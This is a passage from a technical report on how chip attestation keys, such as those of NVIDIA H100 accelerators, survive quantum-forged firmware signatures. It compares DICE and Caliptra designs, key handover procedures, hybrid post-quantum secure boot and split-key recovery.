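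The owner should revoke the key of any chip that is scrapped, lost or unaccounted for. Otherwise, somebody could recover the chip from a waste dealer and use its identity. The revocation list needs a post-quantum signature, and it should include the date from which each revoked key became suspect, so that earlier attestations can still be trusted. The registry also has to verify who is requesting a revocation, because a false one could put a working chip out of service.

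Verifiers need a rule for when they can't get a recent list. ETSI's editors preferred a check that fails by default, because the failure prompts the verifier to fetch new revocation information. In a large cluster, though, failing immediately could stop thousands of chips because of a brief network fault. To avoid this, the verifier could accept a list up to a day old for chips it has already identified, but require a current one before it releases data to a chip for the first time.

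## What enrolment cannot protect if firmware signatures can be forged

Enrolment gives a chip a new key to sign with, but it doesn't change how the chip checks firmware before running it. A boot ROM built to check an RSA or elliptic-curve signature will keep doing so for the life of the chip. Someone who recovered the manufacturer's firmware signing key could sign their own firmware, and the chip would run it. If that firmware could read the enrolled key, the forger could use the key to impersonate the chip, which enrolment was meant to prevent.

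The firmware key is also a better target than the device keys. A quantum computer would take decades to break 400,000 device keys one at a time, but it could expose all 400,000 chips in about an hour by breaking the firmware key, since a single one usually covers a whole product line.

The forger would still have to load the firmware onto each chip, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider. Enrolment forces them to gain control of the server or the board, whereas without it they could imitate an H100 from its public certificate without going near it. But a hospital that rents an H100 can't assume the server's operator is honest. NVIDIA's threat model for the chip, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes attackers who control the host and can load firmware onto the GPU. The objection therefore applies almost fully to the hospital.

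### Copying the key and misusing it

Forged firmware could copy the private key to another machine, which could then impersonate the chip as long as verifiers accepted the key. Reinstalling genuine firmware wouldn't help, because the other machine would still have the copy. The owner would have to revoke the key, and the chip would lose its enrolled identity.

Forged firmware could also leave the key in place and use it to sign false statements. For example, a chip running spyware could report the measurements of NVIDIA's latest release. This harm normally ends when the chip runs genuine firmware again. It becomes permanent if the forged firmware has used the key to authorise a replacement, because the registry would then transfer the chip's identity to a key the forger chose. For chips whose ROM checks only classical signatures, a registry should therefore require a second approval for every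 replacement, such as the owner's post-quantum signature.

### Designs A and B lose the key

Under design A, any signed firmware can read the seed, so forged firmware can copy the key.

In Design B, the chip seals the seed to the firmware's signer, but this would not protect the seed from someone who can forge signatures. The forged signature is valid under the manufacturer's own public key, so none of the inputs to the sealing secret changes. The chip would compute the correct secret and pass it to the forged firmware. Pigweed acknowledges that sealing works well only with some kind of verified boot, in which the chip checks firmware before running it.

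Caliptra's ladder of version keys keeps old firmware from opening newer data. It would have the same weakness on a chip that checks firmware using only classical signatures. The chip reads the version number from the signed firmware package, so a forger could claim a high version and obtain the keys for all earlier ones. Caliptra 2.0 avoids this by also requiring a post-quantum signature on the package.

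Adding the sealing formula's optional hidden value to design B would not reliably stop forged firmware from opening the seed. If the owner kept this extra secret elsewhere and supplied it at each boot, forged firmware couldn't open the seed until the owner did so. But the owner would have no reliable way to tell which firmware was receiving the secret, and so might supply it to forged firmware.

### Design C can keep it

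Design C derives the key from the exact code, so forged firmware gets a different key even though its signature is valid. To get the enrolled key, the forger would need different code with the same hash as the genuine release. With SHA-384, a quantum search for such code would take about 2^192 steps.

The Caliptra boot specification follows this pattern. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM records the measurement of the first updatable firmware in a register, along with the debug state, the security version number and the public keys that the chip used to check the firmware. The ROM derives that firmware's keys from the register's contents. A second register keeps a history across updates that don't fully reset the chip. Later firmware can add entries to both registers but can't clear them, so it can't hide what ran before it.

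A chip running forged firmware would still have a working key, and the layer beneath would certify that key together with the forged firmware's true hash. The hospital's verifier would not find that hash on the list of approved releases, so it would withhold the patient records. But Design C doesn't prevent the forged firmware from running, so an attacker could still use it to disable the chip.

The list of approved releases needs protection too. If it relies on classical certificates, a forger could sign a false list that includes their own firmware. The manufacturer should sign new lists with a post-quantum key and log the old ones before classical signatures can be forged.

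### Where design C can fail

The protection depends on the ROM or other hardware locking the device secret before any updatable firmware runs. If the updatable firmware sets the lock instead, forged firmware can leave the secret unlocked and read it. The forger could then compute the genuine key from the secret and the hash of a genuine release, which is public.

This rules out retrofitting DICE with early firmware that reads a stored secret and then locks the storage. Such a chip loses its key just as it would under design A or B. A chip with standard DICE hardware is better off because its firmware can use the compound device identifier in place of the device secret. Pigweed rates this as secure as a full hardware version if that firmware runs first.

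It is not publicly known whether the H100 passes this test. Gu and colleagues could not trace the exact order in which the internal processors start, because the handover between them happens inside the GPU. NVIDIA would have to confirm that the hardware locks the secrets before updatable firmware runs on the security processor.

Debugging is another possible route to the device secret. Manufacturers often use signatures to authorise debugging, and a forger could sign an authorisation as easily as firmware. A Caliptra 2.0 chip in service sends its identifier and a 48-byte random challenge, and unlocks debugging only if the answer has both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature. The chip also includes its debug state in the key derivation, so enabling debugging changes the firmware's keys. Manufacturers can't add the ML-DSA check to an older chip's ROM, so they should at least confirm that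 debugging exposes neither the device secret nor the enrolled key.

Even if the device secret is well protected, a forged later firmware layer can sometimes get the enrolled key. Suppose the first layer is genuine but accepts the second on a classical signature. If the first layer passes on its own secret, a forged second layer gets the enrolled key. The forged layer gets a different key if the first layer instead measures it and derives a new secret for it. Caliptra's first firmware layer withholds its own secret and signing key from the runtime firmware, and passes on only a secret mixed with the runtime firmware's hash.

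Pigweed adds that an earlier layer must not offer later ones any service that uses its secret. A frozen first layer should therefore certify the next layer's key and measurement, erase its own key, and only then start that layer. If it kept signing messages on request, forged firmware above it could have it sign false statements. For a very large program, a chip may measure only the root of a hash tree and check each page of code as it loads. A bug in that check could let forged pages run under a genuine measurement.

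Bugs in the original firmware are harder to deal with. An attacker can start the genuine first layer, which receives the correct secret, and exploit a bug in that layer to read the secret. Forged signatures would help the attacker, who could then choose what the layer loads next. The first layer should therefore be small and do little beyond checking signatures, hashing and deriving keys. Independent reviewers should examine it before enrolment.

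An owner who fixes the bug also has to stop the chip from running the old release. Chips often block old releases by comparing the version number with a minimum stored in fuses. But a forger could put a newer version number on the old code and sign the package again. If the key depended only on the code, the relabelled release would recover the old key. Caliptra prevents this by including the security version number in the measurement. Pigweed has a field for the version in its configuration data, but using it is optional.

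### Design D keeps the key but may sign lies

In design D, the private key never leaves a hardware block, so forged firmware can't copy it. CHIPS Alliance (2025) designed Caliptra to protect its most valuable secrets even if an attacker controls all the updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own.

Forged firmware can still request signatures from the block. If the firmware writes the attestation report and the block only signs it, the forger can put any measurements in the report. A verifier can then identify the chip but can't tell what it is running. That is enough for a location check, which only requires the right chip to answer quickly, but not for a hospital deciding whether to send patient records.

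For the measurements to be reliable, the hardware has to collect them from code that a forger can't replace. In Caliptra's simpler mode, the main chip's ROM measures its first firmware and sends the result to Caliptra before running that firmware. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight such measurements before its own firmware starts. If the main chip sends more, attestation must be disabled until the next full reset because the record would be incomplete. The keys available to Caliptra's firmware also depend on that firmware's measurement, so the design has the advantages of both C and D.

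A separate security chip, such as a TPM, can't provide this protection by itself, because it records whatever measurements the processor sends. The record can expose forged firmware if the processor's ROM sends the first measurement, but if updatable firmware sends it, forged firmware can send the measurement of a genuine release instead.

### Handing over the key before an update

Design C also changes the key after a genuine update. If the owner has enrolled the main firmware's key instead of the key of a frozen first layer, the enrolled key has to endorse its successor before the update. No standard seems to cover this step, but the DICE layering rules suggest a way.

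Let P be the secret that the first layer holds. From P, that layer can compute the keys for both releases:

K(old) = KeyGen( KDF( P, H(old release) ) )

K(new) = KeyGen( KDF( P, H(new release) ) )

KeyGen turns a seed into a key pair. The handover could then work as follows:

1. The old release downloads the new one and the chip restarts.
2. The first layer checks the manufacturer's post-quantum signature on the new release, computes K(new) and keeps only the public half.
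3. The first layer starts the old release and gives it the new public key and the hash of the new release.
4. The old release signs an endorsement with K(old) that names the device, the hash and the new public key.
5. The owner enters the endorsement in the log and waits for an inclusion proof.
6. The chip installs the new release, which signs a fresh nonce with K(new).

The first layer has to do the calculation because the old release has no access to P and couldn't verify a key supplied by the host. It also has to finish before it starts any later firmware, because it must erase P by then.

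The signature check in step 2 must be post-quantum. With a classical check, a forger could offer their own firmware as the update, and the genuine old key would endorse it. That would do more damage than a false attestation because the endorsement would lead every later verifier to trust the forger's key. The owner's second approval gives some protection if the check has a bug.

The old key also remains a danger after the update, since anyone who can boot and exploit the old release can use that key again. CHIPS Alliance similarly warns that once a Caliptra owner has registered the key that includes their own added randomness, they should not let the manufacturer-level key endorse a different one unless the device repeats the owner's enrolment procedure. Otherwise, someone who stole the device secret in the factory could create the replacement. A registry should likewise retire K(old) as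 soon as K(new) has passed its first test, and investigate any later endorsement by K(old).

This procedure can't replace the first layer. Only the ROM has the secret behind both versions of that layer's key, and a ROM already in service is unlikely to have a handover function. Before the forgery date, the chip can use its classical key to enrol the new one. After that date, the owner would have to boot both versions of the layer over a direct connection, in a room they controlled, and vouch that the two keys came from the same chip.

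Each handover adds about 12 KB to the records if the old and new keys both sign with ML-DSA-87. With four updates a year for ten years, the records would take up about 474 KB for one chip and about 190 GB for a fleet of 400,000. A verifier handling a chip for the first time might have to check 80 signatures. This much storage and checking is manageable, but a well-reviewed frozen layer avoids most of it.

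### Adding a post-quantum check to updatable firmware

Secure boot is quantum-resistant only if the chip checks a post-quantum signature on the first code it runs, according to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026). The paper favours hash-based signatures because firmware signatures must stay secure for many years. But in a chip already in service, the first check is fixed in ROM, so the manufacturer can add a post-quantum check only to a later stage.

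Espressif's *Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets* describes a prototype of this kind for the company's small, inexpensive controllers. The ROM still checks the bootloader with a classical signature. The bootloader then checks the application's ML-DSA-65 signature, then its elliptic-curve signature, and starts the application only if both are valid. The ML-DSA signature also covers the classical signature block, so nobody can swap that block undetected.

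On an ESP32-C5 running at about 80 MHz, the ML-DSA check took about 68 milliseconds in software, and the elliptic-curve check took about 7 milliseconds with hardware acceleration. Running both takes about 75 milliseconds, nearly 11 times as long as the elliptic-curve check alone, but that delay would rarely matter at start-up. Memory is a tighter limit. The prototype reserves 72 KB of temporary memory for the check and 12 KB of flash for the two signature blocks, which is 8 KB more flash than before. The prototype doesn't support the original ESP32.

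The prototype is encouraging evidence that small processors have the resources to run the ML-DSA check, but it doesn't solve the ROM problem. A forger could sign a bootloader that leaves out the check, and the ROM would accept it.

How much the added check helps depends on how firmware reaches the chip. Some controllers keep their bootloader in their own flash memory and accept updates only through the firmware already running. That firmware could require a post-quantum signature on every update, including a new bootloader. A remote forger would then have to get past the check, but someone who could write to the flash directly could bypass it. On the H100, the driver supplies much of the firmware each time the GPU starts, so a malicious host could try to substitute its own each time.

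The check is more useful when combined with design C. If the ROM measures the layer that contains the check, removing the check changes the chip's key, and the verifier detects the change. An intact layer rejects forged firmware above it. The ROM must measure that layer and protect the device secret, but it doesn't need to support ML-DSA.

New chips can put the post-quantum check in the ROM. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has done so since its first samples, according to *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*. It uses SPHINCS+, the scheme on which NIST based SLH-DSA. When the SPHINCS+ check is on, firmware must pass both it and the classical check. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* explains that the developers worried more about bugs in the new code than about the security of SPHINCS+ itself. The classical check also added little to the total time, because SPHINCS+ was much slower.

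Dedicated circuits can reduce that delay. *Resilient cryptography for Internet of Things devices* (2025) reports a secure-boot system that took over four seconds to start a 256 KB firmware image with SPHINCS+, and under 0.4 seconds with hardware acceleration. But the accelerated hash circuit leaked information through side channels, and the proposed fix requires extra circuitry. An owner can't add such a circuit to a chip already in service, so these results are useful for the next generation of chips.

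### Refusing firmware that isn't already approved

Disabling firmware updates would stop attacks that depend on the normal update process, but the ROM would still accept a forged image that someone wrote directly to the flash memory. The owner would also give up security patches, so the next serious bug would be permanent. Disabling updates would not work on a chip that receives its firmware from the host at every start, because there is no stored copy to freeze.

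Switching to another classical signing key would gain little time. Some chips hold the hashes of several public keys and can retire a key pair if its private key leaks. A forger can't attack a spare key while only its hash is public. But the ROM needs the full public key to check the firmware at each full reset, so the firmware package has to include it. Once the manufacturer releases that package, a quantum computer could compute the private key in about an hour.

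A list of permitted firmware hashes would be more effective. If the ROM compared each image with hashes stored in fuses, a forged signature would be useless. But the ROM has to have this feature from the start, and fuse space limits the number of releases. One SHA-384 hash takes 384 fuses, so four releases a year for ten years would need 15,360. A chip with room for only a few hashes could use them for a small first layer of firmware that checks everything else with ML-DSA. The fuses must also block further additions, or forged firmware might add its own hash.

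Reprogrammable chips called FPGAs offer another way to tie a device to specific firmware. MME Consortium's *Enabling Post-Quantum Security on Non-Post-Quantum Devices* (2025) promotes a product called PROTECT, which encrypts the FPGA's configuration file and uses the encrypted file to rebuild the decryption key. PROTECT computes two different hashes of the encrypted file and sends the first to a circuit that responds differently on each chip because of tiny manufacturing differences. It then combines the response with the second hash and a stored value to recover the key. If the file has been changed, PROTECT recovers the wrong key and can't decrypt it.

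The developers say they have implemented PROTECT on several Microchip FPGAs and are working on versions for Xilinx and Altera, but they give no measurements or independent tests. Their design depends on protecting the PROTECT circuit and on a lock that prevents an attacker from setting up the device again with another file. It also needs reprogrammable logic, so it doesn't directly help an H100, whose ROM and key circuits can't change.

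### Outside protection and replacement

Some H100 boards have an external security controller that also checks the firmware of the GPU's security processor. If NVIDIA could add an ML-DSA check to the controller, a forged image for that processor would have to pass that check as well as the boot ROM's. The genuine security processor could then run its own ML-DSA check on the firmware that the driver sends. The two updates together might close the gap without changing the GPU's ROM.

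If the external controller's own first check also relies on a classical signature, a forger could replace the controller's firmware and remove the new protection. CHIPS Alliance also warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by inserting a device between it and the flash memory. The external controller therefore protects better against a remote attacker than against the board's owner.

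Physical custody can fill part of that gap. A company could put its accelerators in locked cages, restrict who can write to the boards' flash memory and control the hosts that supply their firmware. All three matter, because a locked cage doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the host through the network. These precautions may satisfy the company, but the hospital would have to trust the company or an independent custodian.

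If none of these measures is good enough, the remaining option is to replace the chips, which the NSA recommends where necessary. The owner can start with chips that have designs A or B, run on hosts that customers don't trust, and handle valuable data. The owner can move the old chips to work that doesn't depend on attestation.

### Huawei's split-key proposal

Ahola, Sovio and Ekberg (2025), in *Device Boot-up Security Restoration with Post-Quantum Split-key KEM*, propose a way to recover devices after a forger has run malicious firmware on them. All three work at Huawei, and they are mainly concerned with consumer devices, such as phones, that will outlast today's signatures. They conclude that current hardware security doesn't lend itself to simply running two schemes in parallel, with each device sold using a classical scheme and holding a post-quantum one in reserve.

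This is partly because the attacker in their model can break classical cryptography, infect the device and read the secret keys already on it. By the time the owner switches to the reserve scheme, the attacker may have copied its key. An enrolled key under design A or B has the same weakness.

The proposal therefore splits the post-quantum secret between the device and its user. It assumes that the device's half has leaked but the user's half has not, and that the boot ROM is still sound. Both halves are used in MLS-KEM, a modified ML-KEM that can derive a shared key from several secret keys. Ahola and colleagues report that MLS-KEM is about as fast as ML-KEM with similar parameters.

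To restore a device, the user puts it into emergency download mode. In this mode, the protocol runs in the boot ROM, so the compromised firmware never starts. The user supplies their half of the key, and the device and the manufacturer's supply chain authenticate each other and agree on a session key. The supply chain sends new firmware over the encrypted connection, and the device installs it before leaving emergency mode.

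The exchange builds on *Split keys for station-to-station (STS) protocols*, which describes how to divide a secret key among devices that must cooperate to use it. That paper also reports a new reflection attack on the original protocol, in which an attacker sends a participant's own messages back to it. Ahola and colleagues cite a formal proof that the split-key version authenticates both sides and keeps the session key secret if the split-key method is secure. The proof doesn't cover bugs in a particular ROM or the loss of the user's half of the key.

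Before sale, the manufacturer has to put the post-quantum protocol in ROM, give the device and user their key halves, and give the device a trustworthy way to recognise the supply chain. An owner can't add the ROM code later, so the proposal can't help chips already in service without it. It also suits phones better than data centres. A company with 400,000 accelerators would have to guard 400,000 user halves for years, along with a way to put every chip into emergency mode.

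If the restored device's ROM still accepted classical signatures, the forger could reinstall the malicious firmware. A lasting recovery would also need a permanent switch, such as a fuse, that makes the ROM require post-quantum signatures.

### What survives in each design

The table assumes that a forger can sign firmware with the manufacturer's classical key and load it onto an enrolled chip. Only the last row includes an effective post-quantum firmware check.

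| Chip design | Identity | Truthful measurement | Key secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: any signed firmware can read the seed | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| B: seed sealed to the firmware's signer | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| C: hardware locks the device secret before updatable firmware runs | Survives under enrolled or endorsed firmware | Survives if each layer measures the next | Survives unless genuine firmware has an exploitable bug |
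| C: updatable firmware can read the device secret | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| D: firmware writes the report and hardware signs it | Survives if key replacement needs a second approval | Lost | Survives |
| D: hardware also records measurements from the ROM | Survives if key replacement needs a second approval | Survives if each layer measures the next | Survives |
| D: key in a separate security chip | Survives for the security chip only | Lost unless the processor's ROM sends the first measurement | Survives |
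| Any design with an effective post-quantum check on all firmware | Survives | Survives | Survives unless genuine firmware has an exploitable bug |
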